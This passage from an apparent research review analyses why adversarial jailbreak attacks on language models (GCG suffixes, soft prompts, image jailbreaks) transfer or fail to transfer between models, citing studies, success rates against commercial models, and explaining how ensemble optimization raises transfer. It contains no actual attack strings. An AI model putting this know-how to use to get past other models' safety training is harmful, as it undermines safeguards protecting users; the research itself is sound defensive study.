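For language models, Gupta and colleagues needed an attack that resembled a suffix but acted on vectors. They used soft prompts, which are learned vectors that correspond to no text and enter the model directly, where token vectors normally go. A soft prompt fits only models with vectors of the same length, so they sorted eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families into three groups by vector length. They attacked each model five times and tested the resulting soft prompts on the other models in its group. They used a GPT model to rate how harmful and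 helpful the answers were. The soft prompts hardly ever made another model's answers more harmful.

But the attacks were also unstable. The same procedure produced a strong soft prompt on one run and a weak one on the next, and Gupta and colleagues say this limits their conclusions about language models. A failed transfer is informative only when the attack worked on its source model. Some soft prompts worked on their source model and still failed on others, so instability cannot fully explain the failures, but it does reduce the number of informative trials.

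Their comparison with suffixes is also imprecise. They compare the soft prompts with the 2023 suffixes from Vicuna, which showed a gain of about 24% on four commercial models. That figure seems to be an average across very different targets, since those suffixes rarely worked on Claude 1. It also comes from a different kind of judge.

Gupta and colleagues next looked for conditions under which soft prompts do transfer. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved it at four points in each run, which gave 13 models including the original. Soft prompts made on one of these models consistently worked on others, and many worked as well there as on the source model.

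The researchers ran 100 passages of web text through the models and computed two scores to measure how closely the models' vectors matched. Cosine similarity compares the vectors that two models assign to the same passage, coordinate by coordinate. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities among the 100 passages within each model, so rotating one model's vectors doesn't change the score.

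| Pair of models | Average cosine similarity | CKA | Did soft prompts transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the 13 related models | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 | Consistently |
| Two independently developed models | Below 0.05 | From about 0.4 to 0.99 | Hardly ever |

Cosine similarity, unlike CKA, cleanly separates the model pairs that soft prompts transfer between from those they don't. Some independent models had high CKA scores, meaning that their patterns of similarities were nearly the same, yet soft prompts did not transfer between them. The proof predicts this for models that differ by a rotation. The high scores may also be partly an artefact, because the formula that Gupta and colleagues print omits the centring step. Without that step, any large component common to all of a model's vectors pushes the score toward 1.

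*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the retitled version of the paper, names "geometric alignment" as the deciding mechanism. For soft prompts, the evidence points to a narrow kind of alignment, in which the same coordinates have to do the same job in both models. But the related models also behave alike, because light fine-tuning changes a model little, so a stricter test would rotate the internal coordinates of one of the 13 models and adjust its weights to match. Its behaviour would stay the same, but soft prompts from related models should stop working on it.

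### Why image jailbreaks do not transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) prompted this research. A vision-language model answers questions about images as well as text. In the design the study tested most, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network called a projector converts these into vectors the language model can take in, and the language model writes the answer. An attacker can optimize the picture so that the model complies with harmful requests.

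Schaeffer and colleagues tested image attacks on more than 40 open models. Every image optimized on a single model worked on that model across many requests, but none transferred fully to another model, even when the two shared an image encoder or a language model. Safety training affected neither the attack's success nor its transfer.

They then made an image on one model and tested it on three near-copies, which had started from identical weights and trained on the same data plus some more. On these models, the image raised a judge model's score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source model. They also tested later stages of the source model's own training. The image became less effective as training went on, and by the end of the third pass through the data the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

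The attack failed completely on one near-copy of the source model. Its makers had trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model, whereas in the source model both were trained together from the start. Because the two models started from identical components, Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the way image vectors enter the language model plays a critical role in transfer.

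Gupta and colleagues explain these results by treating text as the real input of such a model. An image reaches the language model only as vectors from a projector, and each projector learns its own coordinates, so an optimized image is closer to a soft prompt than to a suffix. They support this explanation with two experiments on the same suite of models.

In one, they optimized text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tested them on 14 others, with no image present. Every suffix transferred to some targets, but the success rate for the same suffix could range from 0 to 100% across targets. The suffixes tended to work better on targets that contained the same language model as the sources, while the image encoder made little difference. Some of the successful answers did not begin with the stock affirmative opening, which suggests that the suffixes did more in the target than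 force a particular first word.

These targets are not a fair sample of chat models, because many contain the same few language models and training a language model to handle images can undo some of its safety training. The experiment shows that text attacks can transfer between models where image attacks do not, which is the contrast Gupta and colleagues set out to explain. But the distinction between text and vectors does not explain the spread from 0 to 100%, which is just as important.

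In the other experiment, they skipped the projector and optimized the vectors it would have produced, and these attacks transferred to other models. This fits their explanation that projectors are the obstacle to transfer. They also found that no two models had similar image vectors just after the projector. But soft prompts, which enter at the same point, did not transfer between independent language models. The two results are compatible only if the vision-language models in the test were built on closely related language models.

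Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested a rival explanation, that images give the attacker too much freedom. They estimated that there are roughly 10^100 possible suffixes of the usual length and about 10^2,000,000 possible images of the size they used. With so many images, a search can easily find one that exploits a peculiarity of the source model. The same objection applies to the soft prompts, which consist of continuous numbers. They differ from suffixes both in where the attack enters the model and in how much freedom the attacker has.

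Results from image classifiers help separate the two explanations. An image perturbation also has thousands of adjustable numbers, yet it transferred well when applied to the input, so having many adjustable numbers doesn't by itself prevent transfer. However, those perturbations were limited in size, which may have kept the search away from the strangest solutions.

Two further findings are harder to fit with this explanation. Rando and colleagues found that image jailbreaks also transfer poorly among models trained to process images and text together from the start, so a separately trained projector can't be the cause there. Gupta and colleagues suspect that these models also represent images in dissimilar ways, but did not test this. Other groups have reported image attacks that do transfer. Gupta and colleagues point out that those attacks relied on meaningful content in the picture,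 aimed at one particular output, or only made answers more toxic in general.

### Do models agree about gibberish?

The proof is circular for suffixes because it assumes that two networks give the same output for every possible input, which already includes requests with a suffix. Real models agree only approximately, and mostly on text like their training data. Suffixes are unlike that text, so we still need to explain why two models agree on them.

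The search makes the problem worse because it looks for strings that have an unusual effect on the source model. Suppose a string's effect on each model is the sum of a part common to both models and a part specific to that model, and that these parts are independent, normally distributed and equally variable across strings. If a search finds a string that lowers the source's refusal score by 4, the expected drop in the target is only 2, because on average half of the effect is specific to the source. If the target needs a drop of 3 to comply, a typical suffix will fail on it. Partial agreement between the models would therefore produce patchy transfer, which is what experiments find.

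*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) tested 100 three-token prompts that made GPT-2 produce a particular two-token toxic phrase on a version of GPT-3. Half produced the phrase's first token, but only 4% produced the whole phrase. By a manual count, 21% of the outputs were toxic. Zou and colleagues appear to have taken their figure of roughly half from this paper, so the usual summary of it overstates how often the prompts worked.

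*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed and McCabe, 2023) reports that unintelligible prompts, found by searching for ones that make a model behave as it would for a given natural prompt, also transfer between models. The strongest evidence of this kind comes from Duan, Zhao and colleagues' *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025). They started from an ordinary passage, shuffled its words, added stray symbols, and searched for a garbled version that two small models could translate back into the original. Then they asked five other models, including GPT-4o, plain questions about the passage. One set of passages described invented things, so that a model couldn't answer from memory, and another consisted of simple arithmetic problems.

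| Version of the passage | Correct answers about invented things (%) | Correct answers to arithmetic problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 88 |
| Shuffled, with stray symbols | 54 | 27 |
| Garbled by the search | 80 | 54 |

The search made the passages easier for models that were not used in it, although a person could hardly read them. Duan and colleagues also found that models without any chat training kept about half of their accuracy on the garbled arithmetic problems, so the ability to handle garbled text comes at least partly from learning to predict text. This supports the view that similar training leads to similar responses even to strange strings.

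However, these strings contain many words and fragments from the original passage, and Duan and colleagues conclude that models ignore the noise and piece together the meaning from the relevant words. Agreement between models on these strings is therefore less surprising than it would be on strings that weren't derived from meaningful text.

Duan and colleagues also ran a counterpart to Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with relabelled pictures. They fine-tuned models on garbled instructions paired with normal answers, and judges rated these models about as highly as models trained on readable instructions, with win rates of 47 to 52%. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because a model can learn a lot about answering from the intact answers alone, whereas the fragile features were the only link between picture and label in the picture experiment. On two of the knowledge tests, Llama 3 8B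 did at least as well after training with random or empty instructions as with readable ones.

Other research suggests that the parts of a string that transfer are those that resemble normal language. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites a 2023 study by Rakotonirina and colleagues, which found that the machine-generated prompts that transferred best contained a larger share of English words and depended less on word order for their effect.

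The clearest counterexample uses GCG. Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024), in *TRAP*, used it to identify which model runs behind an application. They asked for a random number and optimized a suffix that made one particular model give a number they had chosen in advance. Other models gave other numbers. With a single question, the method identified the right model more than 95% of the time and misidentified a different one less than 0.2% of the time. It remained reliable when the other models had trained on the same data. However, the suffixes still worked on slightly modified versions of the model they were optimized on.

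Before this worked properly, Gubri and colleagues had to add a filter to remove digits and number words from the suffixes. The search kept putting the chosen number into the suffix in other forms, such as Roman numerals or another language, and another model could presumably have understood such hints. With the filter in place, the suffixes were specific to the source model.

A jailbreak suffix is easier to transfer than one that makes a model answer with a particular number. Models have no common reason to choose the same number, but all of them learned both to comply and to refuse, and many strings might push them toward complying. *TRAP* therefore doesn't show that jailbreak suffixes must fail on other models. It does rule out the simple version of the view, in which training on similar data makes models respond alike to any string a search finds. Models must be similar in some way specific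 to compliance and refusal, and the other explanations are attempts to identify it.

Counting two models as functionally similar whenever they respond alike to the same jailbreaks would make the view true by definition, so it would no longer explain transfer. A fair test would measure how closely two models' next-token probabilities agree on unreadable strings that nobody optimized to jailbreak them, and check whether that agreement predicts suffix transfer better than agreement on ordinary text does.

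### Three meanings of "shared"

Gupta and colleagues write that models' internal representations differ, while Angell and colleagues write that transfer emerges from shared representations. The claims are compatible because they refer to different kinds of similarity.

Two models may have the same coordinates, so that a given vector represents the same thing in both. They may have the same neighbourhoods, so that both place the same prompts close together. Or they may have the same function, so that both give the same answer to the same text. The table shows what happens to each kind of similarity when someone transforms one model's vectors and adjusts its weights to compensate, as in the proof.

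| What two models share | How to measure it | After rotating one model | After stretching one model along one axis | Experiments that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Cosine similarity of matching vectors | Lost | Changed | Soft prompts, image jailbreaks |
| Neighbourhoods | Overlap of nearest neighbours | Kept | Can be lost | Comparison of 20 models, distillation |
| Function | Agreement of outputs | Kept | Kept | Perturbed pictures, text suffixes, garbled passages, *TRAP* |

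Stretching one coordinate can change which prompts are nearest neighbours. For example, if three prompts are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the first prompt's nearest neighbour is the second. Multiplying every first coordinate by 10 and dividing the weight on that coordinate by 10 leaves the outputs the same, but it moves the second prompt to (10, 0), so the first prompt's nearest neighbour is now the third.

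Suffixes can transfer between models without matching coordinates. The independent models in the soft-prompt experiment had almost none, and suffixes have transferred between models whose vectors have different numbers of coordinates. The failure of soft prompts and images to transfer is therefore weak evidence about suffixes, because it concerns a kind of similarity that suffix transfer doesn't require.

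It is harder to tell whether transfer depends on similar neighbourhoods or similar function. Distillation changes both, so it can't separate them. The stretched model has different neighbourhoods, but every suffix would still work on it, so similar neighbourhoods are not strictly necessary. The example of a Llama model before and after refusal training suggests that they are not sufficient either.

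## Whether common ancestry, training data or tokenizers explain transfer

If two models have similar refusal directions, neighbourhoods or responses to text, one possible cause is the convergence between independent models that the Platonic representation hypothesis proposes. A more mundane possibility is common ancestry or training data, since many chat models were built from the same few released models, or trained on another model's answers or the same web pages.

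If capable models converge on similar internal representations, a suffix found on one open model threatens all of them. If transfer instead depends on models being related, suffixes should work within a lineage and mostly fail outside it, and the high success rates of 2023 might owe a lot to how closely related that year's models were.

### Four kinds of kinship

Developers can make one model from another by training it further, or by using its answers to train a model with different weights. Two models are also related if their pretraining text overlaps or they use the same tokenizer. Models are often related in more than one of these ways, which makes the effects on transfer hard to separate.

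| Pair of models | Same base weights | One learned from the other's answers | Same pretraining data | Same tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat and a version fine-tuned on mathematics | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B | No | Not directly | Yes | Yes |
| Vicuna and ChatGPT | No | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Llama 3 and GPT-4 | No | Unknown | Unknown | Largely |

An experiment on two models with common ancestry, training data and a tokenizer can show that they have the same weaknesses, but not which of these shared features is responsible. Comparing different sizes of Llama 2, which share data and a tokenizer but not weights, narrows this down a little. Suffixes have failed to transfer between them, so the same data and tokenizer are not enough to ensure transfer.

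### Descendants of the same model

The evidence is strongest for common ancestry through inherited weights. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight released chat models, which they call "pretrained" although all eight had already had safety training. They fine-tuned each model separately on five ordinary datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming and one of school mathematics. The resulting models still refused nearly all harmful requests without a jailbreak. But GCG jailbreaks worked on a fine-tuned model significantly more often when they had been optimized on its parent than when they had been optimized on an unrelated model.

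Only some of the parent's jailbreaks survived fine-tuning, and Tan and colleagues asked whether the parent's activations reveal which ones. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts transfer when

w · h + b > 0,

where h is the parent's activation for a jailbreak at a given layer. They fitted w and b to the results from four of a parent's five descendants and tested the prediction on the fifth. For descendants of Llama 2 7B Chat, accuracy rose with depth and levelled off at around 75% from about the fifteenth layer. It held up even when the fifth descendant was the one fine-tuned on mathematics and none of the other four had been.

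The probe uses only the parent's activations, so it must be detecting something that existed before fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues suggest that the jailbreaks that transfer push activations out of the regions where safety training takes effect, and that ordinary fine-tuning leaves those regions in place. This is similar to the refusal-direction view, in which common ancestry would explain why the parent and its descendant have the same direction, and the shift in activations would explain how one suffix jailbreaks both.

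But the five descendants are closely related, so a jailbreak that works on four of them is likely to work on the fifth. The probe's accuracy also doesn't show that it detects anything specific to the lineage. If it predicted transfer to unrelated models equally well, it would be detecting jailbreaks that work on models in general. The soft-prompt experiments did include unrelated models, and attacks transferred almost only between relatives.

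### When a small change stops transfer

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, report what looks like the opposite result. They adapted three open chat models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA,

where B and A are thin matrices with few entries. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank of the correction is 8, for example, B and A together have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many as W. Suffixes optimized on the original models often worked on those models, but their success rate on the adapted versions was zero. Du and colleagues conclude that suffixes hardly transfer in either direction between a model and its adapted version.

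But these adapters were trained as a defence against suffixes. The training makes certain "trap" strings score well in a suffix search without leading to harmful answers, so the search gets stuck on them. Suffixes optimized on an adapted model failed on that model too, while some had a limited effect on the original. The zeros therefore reflect the target's resistance to suffixes from any source, and are little evidence of how well a weakness transfers between related models.

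The experiment shows that sharing base weights doesn't guarantee transfer. An adapter far smaller than the model can remove an inherited weakness if it is trained to do so. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning would have the same effect, and the results for descendants trained on instructions, programming and mathematics suggest that it often doesn't. To test this, Du and colleagues would have needed a control adapter of the same size, trained on a harmless task. Their ablation makes this control more important because it leaves unclear which part of the training protects the model. When they removed any one or two of the four terms in the training objective, GCG still failed on all 25 harmful requests, compared with a 16% success rate on the undefended model.

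### Vicuna and ChatGPT

The best-known explanation based on kinship between models is that one was trained on the other's answers. Zou and colleagues found that their suffixes worked much better on the GPT models than on Claude, and suggested that this was "potentially owing to the fact that Vicuna itself is trained on outputs from ChatGPT". Vicuna's developers had fine-tuned a Llama model on users' conversations with ChatGPT. If Vicuna learned to refuse by imitating ChatGPT, a suffix that overcomes Vicuna's refusals might also overcome ChatGPT's. In the distillation experiments of Angell and colleagues, a student model was likewise trained on a teacher's outputs, and transfer from student to teacher rose.

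The 2023 results only partly fit the conjecture. Suffixes optimized on Vicuna worked nearly as well on PaLM-2 as on the GPT models, although Vicuna was not trained on PaLM-2's answers and PaLM-2 had more chances to comply. Adding Guanaco as a source made Claude 1 vulnerable too, although neither source was trained on Claude's answers. The experiment couldn't test the conjecture directly because every suffix was optimized at least partly on Vicuna. A direct test would need suffixes from models that were not trained on ChatGPT's answers, tried on the same targets.

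Two later studies, *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) and *TrapSuffix*, include such a comparison, though neither was designed to test the conjecture. The table gives their success rates in percent. The *TrapSuffix* figures are for suffixes from the undefended models.

| Study | Source model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro or 2.0 Flash |
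|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurlanov and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | 51.2 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| | Qwen 7B | 70.7 | 9.8 | 22.0 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 68.3 | 14.6 | 31.7 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 51.2 | 14.6 | 22.0 |
| Du and colleagues | Vicuna 13B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 | 4 | 22 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 14 | 11 | 20 |

The two studies used different search methods, and Nurlanov and colleagues allowed many attempts per request, so only comparisons within a study are meaningful. Vicuna ties for last as a source of suffixes for GPT-3.5 in one study and is last in the other. Learning from ChatGPT did not make Vicuna's suffixes work better on GPT-3.5 than suffixes from other models.

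A weaker version of the conjecture remains possible. Vicuna's suffixes transferred poorly in general, but Vicuna's relationship to ChatGPT might still have made them work better on OpenAI's models than on others. In both studies, Vicuna is the only source whose suffixes succeeded more often on the GPT-4 model than on Gemini. This evidence is weak. The percentages in the first study correspond to 41 requests, so Vicuna's 9.8% on GPT-4 and 4.9% on Gemini are four successes and two. Its suffixes succeeded 21 times on GPT-3.5, but every source in that study did better on GPT-3.5 than on Gemini.

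The first study used a version of Vicuna built on the same base model as Llama 2 7B Chat, so the two models share pretraining data, a tokenizer and the weights from which fine-tuning started. Yet Llama 2's suffixes worked on Gemini for 13 of the 41 requests, while Vicuna's worked for two. The difference must come mostly from the models' later training or from chance in the suffix search.

### Similarity within and between families

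In the *TrapSuffix* study, transfer between undefended models was not strongest within model families, although it should be if common ancestry were the main cause. Suffixes from Qwen 2.5 succeeded on 3% of requests to a Qwen 2 model, while suffixes from Llama 3 succeeded on 16%. Suffixes from all three source models had their highest or nearly highest success rates, 25 to 48%, on Yi 1.5, a model from another company. Some of these successes may not be transfer, since there is no measurement of how often Yi answers the same requests without a suffix. Even so, how easy a target is to jailbreak can evidently matter more than its relationship to the source.

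Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, tested whether similarity between models is related to transfer, separately for pairs within a family and pairs from different families. They measured similarity on harmful prompts at a middle layer with CKA, one of the two scores from the soft-prompt experiments, and computed its Spearman rank correlation with the success rate of transferred GCG suffixes. This correlation is 1 if more similar pairs always have higher success rates and −1 if they always have lower ones. It was 0.91 within families and −0.34 between them. Three other similarity measures gave the same pattern, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.74 within families and from −0.30 to −0.69 between them.

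Wertheizer and colleagues take the result within families as a sign that transfer depends on similar representations. But convergence predicts a positive correlation between families too, and the correlation there is negative. A few easily jailbroken models that happen to be unlike the rest could produce this negative correlation even if similarity doesn't prevent transfer. The analysis covers only 13 models, each of which appears in 12 of the 78 pairs. One of the three "families" is labelled "Eastern", which suggests a region more than common ancestry.

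The split bears on the earlier comparison of 20 models, in which Angell and colleagues analysed pairs from the same family and from different families together. Pooling can hide a reversal. Take six invented pairs of models:

| Relationship | Similarity | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Different families | 0.2 | 15% |
| Different families | 0.3 | 10% |
| Different families | 0.4 | 5% |
| Same family | 0.7 | 30% |
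| Same family | 0.8 | 40% |
| Same family | 0.9 | 50% |

The rank correlation is 0.77 over all six pairs but −1 over the pairs from different families. The same pattern may not hold among the 20 models, since that study measured similarity differently and included few suffixes. Computing the 20-model correlation for cross-family pairs alone would show whether it supports convergence.

Wertheizer and colleagues also tried to change similarity directly. They trained adapters that push a model's representations of harmful prompts away from those of another model, and the success rate of transferred attacks on Mistral fell from 36% to about 1%. However, the training also pulled harmful prompts toward a refusal direction and rewarded the model for refusing. When the researchers left out the term that reduces similarity, transfer fell to zero even though CKA on harmful prompts was 0.58, compared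 with 0.28 for the adapter they chose. The experiment therefore does not show that reducing similarity reduces transfer. The term did help to keep the model usable, because the model trained without it refused far more borderline harmless requests.

### Overlapping pretraining data

Nearly all large language models are trained on scraped web text, and their developers rarely publish the exact dataset. Outsiders therefore usually don't know how much training text two commercial models share, and observational studies can't separate the effect of this overlap from the effect of convergence.

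*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) splits a dataset into two new ones with a chosen amount of overlap, trains a model on each and compares the models' representations. The split can be by image class or text style. Wertheizer and colleagues cite the study as showing that overlap in training data drives both representational similarity and transfer.

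That supports kinship as an explanation in general but doesn't settle the question for suffixes. Researchers don't seem to have run a controlled experiment that pretrains language models on datasets with a known overlap, gives them identical safety training and measures how well suffixes transfer between them. Such an experiment would be expensive, because each level of overlap requires pretraining at least one more model.

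It would also need to define overlap carefully. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* cites earlier work in which models had similar representations even though they were trained on separate samples from the same source, such as different collections of face images. Two language models could also have no documents in common and still learn the same patterns from the same kinds of web page. That would be a weaker kind of convergence than the Platonic hypothesis proposes, though it would not be kinship in the narrow sense.

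### What another tokenizer does to a suffix

GCG selects tokens, but the target model receives text, which its own tokenizer splits again. If the search produces the harmless string "bluebirdsong tea", for example, the target's tokenizer may split it into different tokens from the ones GCG selected.

| Tokenizer | Tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Source model's | blue, bird, song, tea | 4 |
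| Target model's | blue, birds, on, g, tea | 5 |

Suppose the source model's tokenizer splits "birdsong" into "bird" and "song", while the target's splits it into "birds", "on" and "g". The target then doesn't receive the tokens whose effect the search measured. If the search replaces "bird" with "fish", only one token changes in the source's input, but the target's input may change from "birds", "on" and "g" to "fish" and "song". A replacement that improves the suffix on the source can therefore be a quite different change to the target's input. Even where the tokens are the same, each model has learned its own vector for them.

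Two of the source's four tokens also appear in the target's version, so the token consistency is 50%. Starting from the target's five tokens, it is 40%. Across six tokenizers, Nurlanov and colleagues found that 49% of one vocabulary appears in another on average, but that token consistency was 84% for suffixes optimized on several models. They take this as evidence that the search had found patterns common to the models, but suffixes optimized on one model already scored 81.1%. The comparison with vocabularies is also misleading, because vocabularies contain many tokens that seldom occur in text, so ordinary English might well score above 49% too.

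Some changes were larger than the averages suggest. The tokenizer of Baichuan 2, a Chinese open model, split the single-model suffixes into an average of 27 tokens, compared with about 20 for Llama 2's. Only 54% of those 27 tokens also appeared in Llama 2's version.

The same study allows a rough test of whether this matters for transfer. The vocabularies of Qwen and Llama 3 contain nearly all the tokens that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use, and all of these tokenizers split the suffixes almost identically. Llama 2's tokenizer, which Vicuna also uses, matches them less closely. If receiving the same tokens were important, suffixes from Qwen and Llama 3 should work better on the GPT models. On GPT-3.5, their average success rate was 61%, compared with 60% for suffixes from Llama 2 and Vicuna. On GPT-4, both averages were 12.2%. Four source models are too few to rule out a modest effect, but a tokenizer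 mismatch doesn't appear to be the usual reason suffixes fail on these targets.

### Separating the kinds of kinship

An experiment could settle this by training target models that differ in only one connection to the source model, such as shared ancestry, training data or tokenizer. All the targets would need the same safety training, with example answers written by people, so that none learned from another model's answers unless the experiment called for it.

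| Target model | Weights | Pretraining documents | Tokenizer | Learned from the source's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | From the source's base model | Same | Same | No |
| B | New random start | Same | Same | No |
| C | New random start | Different, from the same websites | Same | No |
| D | New random start | Same | Different | No |
| E | New random start | Different, from the same websites | Same | Yes |
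| F | New random start | Different, from other kinds of source | Different | No |

If suffixes transferred better to model A than to model B, the difference would be due to the shared weights. Comparing B with C would isolate the effect of training on the same documents, comparing B with D would isolate the effect of the tokenizer, and comparing C with E would isolate the effect of training on the source model's answers. Model F would have none of these four connections to the source, so transfer to it would be the clearest sign of convergence.

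The researchers would also have to optimize suffixes directly on each target to check that the targets are about equally hard to jailbreak. Otherwise, a low rate on F might only mean that F is more likely to refuse. Each row would need several models with different random starts, since two models trained in the same way can differ by chance. Using small models would make the experiment practical, but it could only test part of the dispute, because suffixes might transfer between large, unrelated models even if they failed to transfer to a small F.

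## Why optimizing against several models at once helps

Researchers who want a suffix to transfer often run the search on several source models at once, which is called ensemble optimization. Zou and colleagues did this by adding up the source models' losses:

L_total = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_k,

where L_i is the loss from the single-model search, computed on source model i. The search keeps token replacements that lower the total.

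The usual explanation is that a suffix optimized against one model exploits both weaknesses that other models share and weaknesses specific to that model, which don't help against a different target. Joint optimization minimizes the sum of the models' losses. A token replacement that exploits a shared weakness lowers every term in that sum, while one that exploits a model-specific weakness lowers only one, so a joint search should produce a suffix that relies more on shared weaknesses.

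The logarithm in the loss strengthens this effect. Suppose one suffix gives the affirmative opening a probability of 0.9 on one source model and 0.01 on another, while a second suffix gives it 0.3 on both. The first has the higher average probability, but its total loss is 4.7, compared with 2.4 for the second, so the search favors the suffix that works moderately well on both models.

### Origins in image classification

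Optimizing against several models at once predates jailbreak suffixes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, hypothesized that a picture altered to fool several classifiers is more likely to fool another one. They held out each of five classifiers in turn and altered 100 pictures so that the other four would give a particular wrong label. The held-out classifier gave that label for 11 to 46% of the pictures, compared with at most 4% when they altered pictures using only one classifier. The pictures made using four classifiers were more distorted, but increasing the distortion of pictures made using one did not make the held-out classifier more likely to give the chosen label.

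Three of the five classifiers were ResNets. When the held-out classifier was a ResNet, the other two ResNets were among the sources, and the rate was 38 to 46%. The rate was only 24% for one of the remaining classifiers and 11% for the other, GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet was easy to fool in general, since pictures made on any single model led it to some wrong label at least 82% of the time. Some of what the joint search found may therefore have been common to ResNets rather than to all classifiers.

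### A linear illustration

A made-up linear example shows how much a joint search could gain. Suppose each model has a sensitivity vector, which is the direction of change in the input that most reduces refusal. This vector is the sum of a shared vector s of length 1, the same in every model, and a private vector p of length 2. All these vectors are at right angles to one another. An attack on k source models follows the average of their sensitivities:

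a = s + (p₁ + … + p_k) / k.

Averaging leaves the shared part at length 1 but shrinks the private part to 2/√k, which is 2 for one source model and 1 for four. The attack's cosine similarity with the sensitivity of an unseen model is then

1 / (√5 × √(1 + 4/k)).

For an attack of fixed length, the effect on a model is proportional to this cosine.

| Source models | Length of the attack's private part | Cosine with each source model | Cosine with an unseen model |
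|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Adding source models makes the attack weaker on those models but stronger on others. If a target complies only when the cosine is at least 0.3, an attack optimized on one source model fails and an attack optimized on four works, so a modest gain in the shared part can produce a large jump in success. If the target's threshold is 0.5, the attack fails however many source models the search uses.

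The gain also depends on how different the sources are. Suppose half of the squared length of each private vector is common to a model family. Averaging over members of that family doesn't remove the common half, so for a target outside the family, even an unlimited number of sources from within it gives a cosine of 0.26, the same as two unrelated sources. This matters in practice because token-replacement gradients are easy to add up only when the source models share a tokenizer. The four source models in the 2023 experiment were two sizes of Vicuna and two of Guanaco. Meade and colleagues could not combine Gemma or Starling models with models from other families because their tokenizers differed.

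Any two models in the illustration have sensitivities with a cosine of 0.20, but Liu and colleagues found that the corresponding cosines between their real classifiers were close to 0. On a strictly linear account, almost nothing should have transferred. However, they also found that the boundaries of the region in which a classifier labels a picture correctly lined up well between models. The models were similar in how they responded to larger changes to the picture, not in their gradients at the starting point. A linear approximation is probably even less reliable for a suffix search, because the search replaces whole tokens.

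### What the shared part would be

The account doesn't specify what the models share, so it is compatible with every explanation of transfer. Each explanation would describe the two parts differently.

| Explanation | Shared part | Private part |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | Features of text that reduce refusal in every model | Features that reduce it in one model only |
| Attention hijacking | Tokens that attract attention in any transformer | A match between the suffix and one model's chat template |
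| Similar representations | Flaws in how models represent text generally | Flaws in one model's representations |
| Similar behaviour | Responses that models learn from similar data | Responses to strange strings on which models disagree |
| Common ancestry | Weaknesses from the same weights, data or tokenizer | Weaknesses from a model's separate training |

The explanations differ about which source model would be most useful to add. If suffixes work by hijacking attention, a source with a different chat template should help, because the suffix could no longer depend on one template. If common ancestry matters most, the best addition would be a relative of the target. If similar representations matter most, the best addition would be a model that represents ordinary text as the target does, whether or not the two are related. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing such additions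 while keeping the number of source models fixed. Showing only that four sources work better than one would not favor any of the explanations.

### The comparison from 2023

The best-known evidence for ensemble optimization comes from Zou and colleagues, who compared suffixes optimized against two models with a suffix optimized against four. Adding the two Guanaco models raised the average success rate over the five commercial targets from 20.6% to 30.4%. Most of this gain came from Claude 1. The average over the other four targets rose only from 25.1% to 28.6%, and the rate on GPT-4 fell.

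The comparison is fairer than it looks in one respect, because the two-model and four-model suffixes took roughly the same computation to find. The researchers ran the two-model search twice, each time with the same number of steps as the four-model search, and reported the better suffix for each target. The suffixes from Vicuna therefore also had the advantage of selection, but they still did worse on four of the five targets.

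However, the four-model result comes from a single suffix. Meade and colleagues repeated the same procedure on Llama 2 7B and found that the suffixes varied a lot. The 2023 table also has no suffix from Guanaco alone. Guanaco may have been a better source for Claude 1 than Vicuna was, in which case combining models contributed little to the improvement.

Another result from the same paper makes this more plausible. In a separate comparison of source models, the suffix with the highest average transfer came from Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's answers, so evidently it matters which source models are used as well as how many are used.

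Zou and colleagues also observed that suffixes optimized on several requests and several models were more likely to have some recognizable structure, though they describe this observation as anecdotal. We would expect this if what the models share includes ordinary language, which every model learned.

### Evidence that suffixes overfit their source

If the usual explanation is right, a suffix optimized against one model should depend on that model's peculiarities. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, argue that it does. To measure how much each part of a prompt affects a model's judgement of the user's intent, they added a short unfinished sentence about the intent, removed one token of the prompt at a time, and recorded how much the model's next-word prediction changed.

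The paper's worked example uses a five-word harmful request and a suffix optimized on Llama 2 7B Chat. The target is the 13B version. The table adds up the paper's percentages separately for the two words that reveal the harmful intent and the three that don't.

| Model and prompt | Two harmful words | Three neutral words | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, request alone | 58 | 42 | – |
| Source, with suffix | 15 | 22 | 63 |
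| Target, request alone | 58 | 42 | – |
| Target, with suffix | 26 | 39 | 35 |

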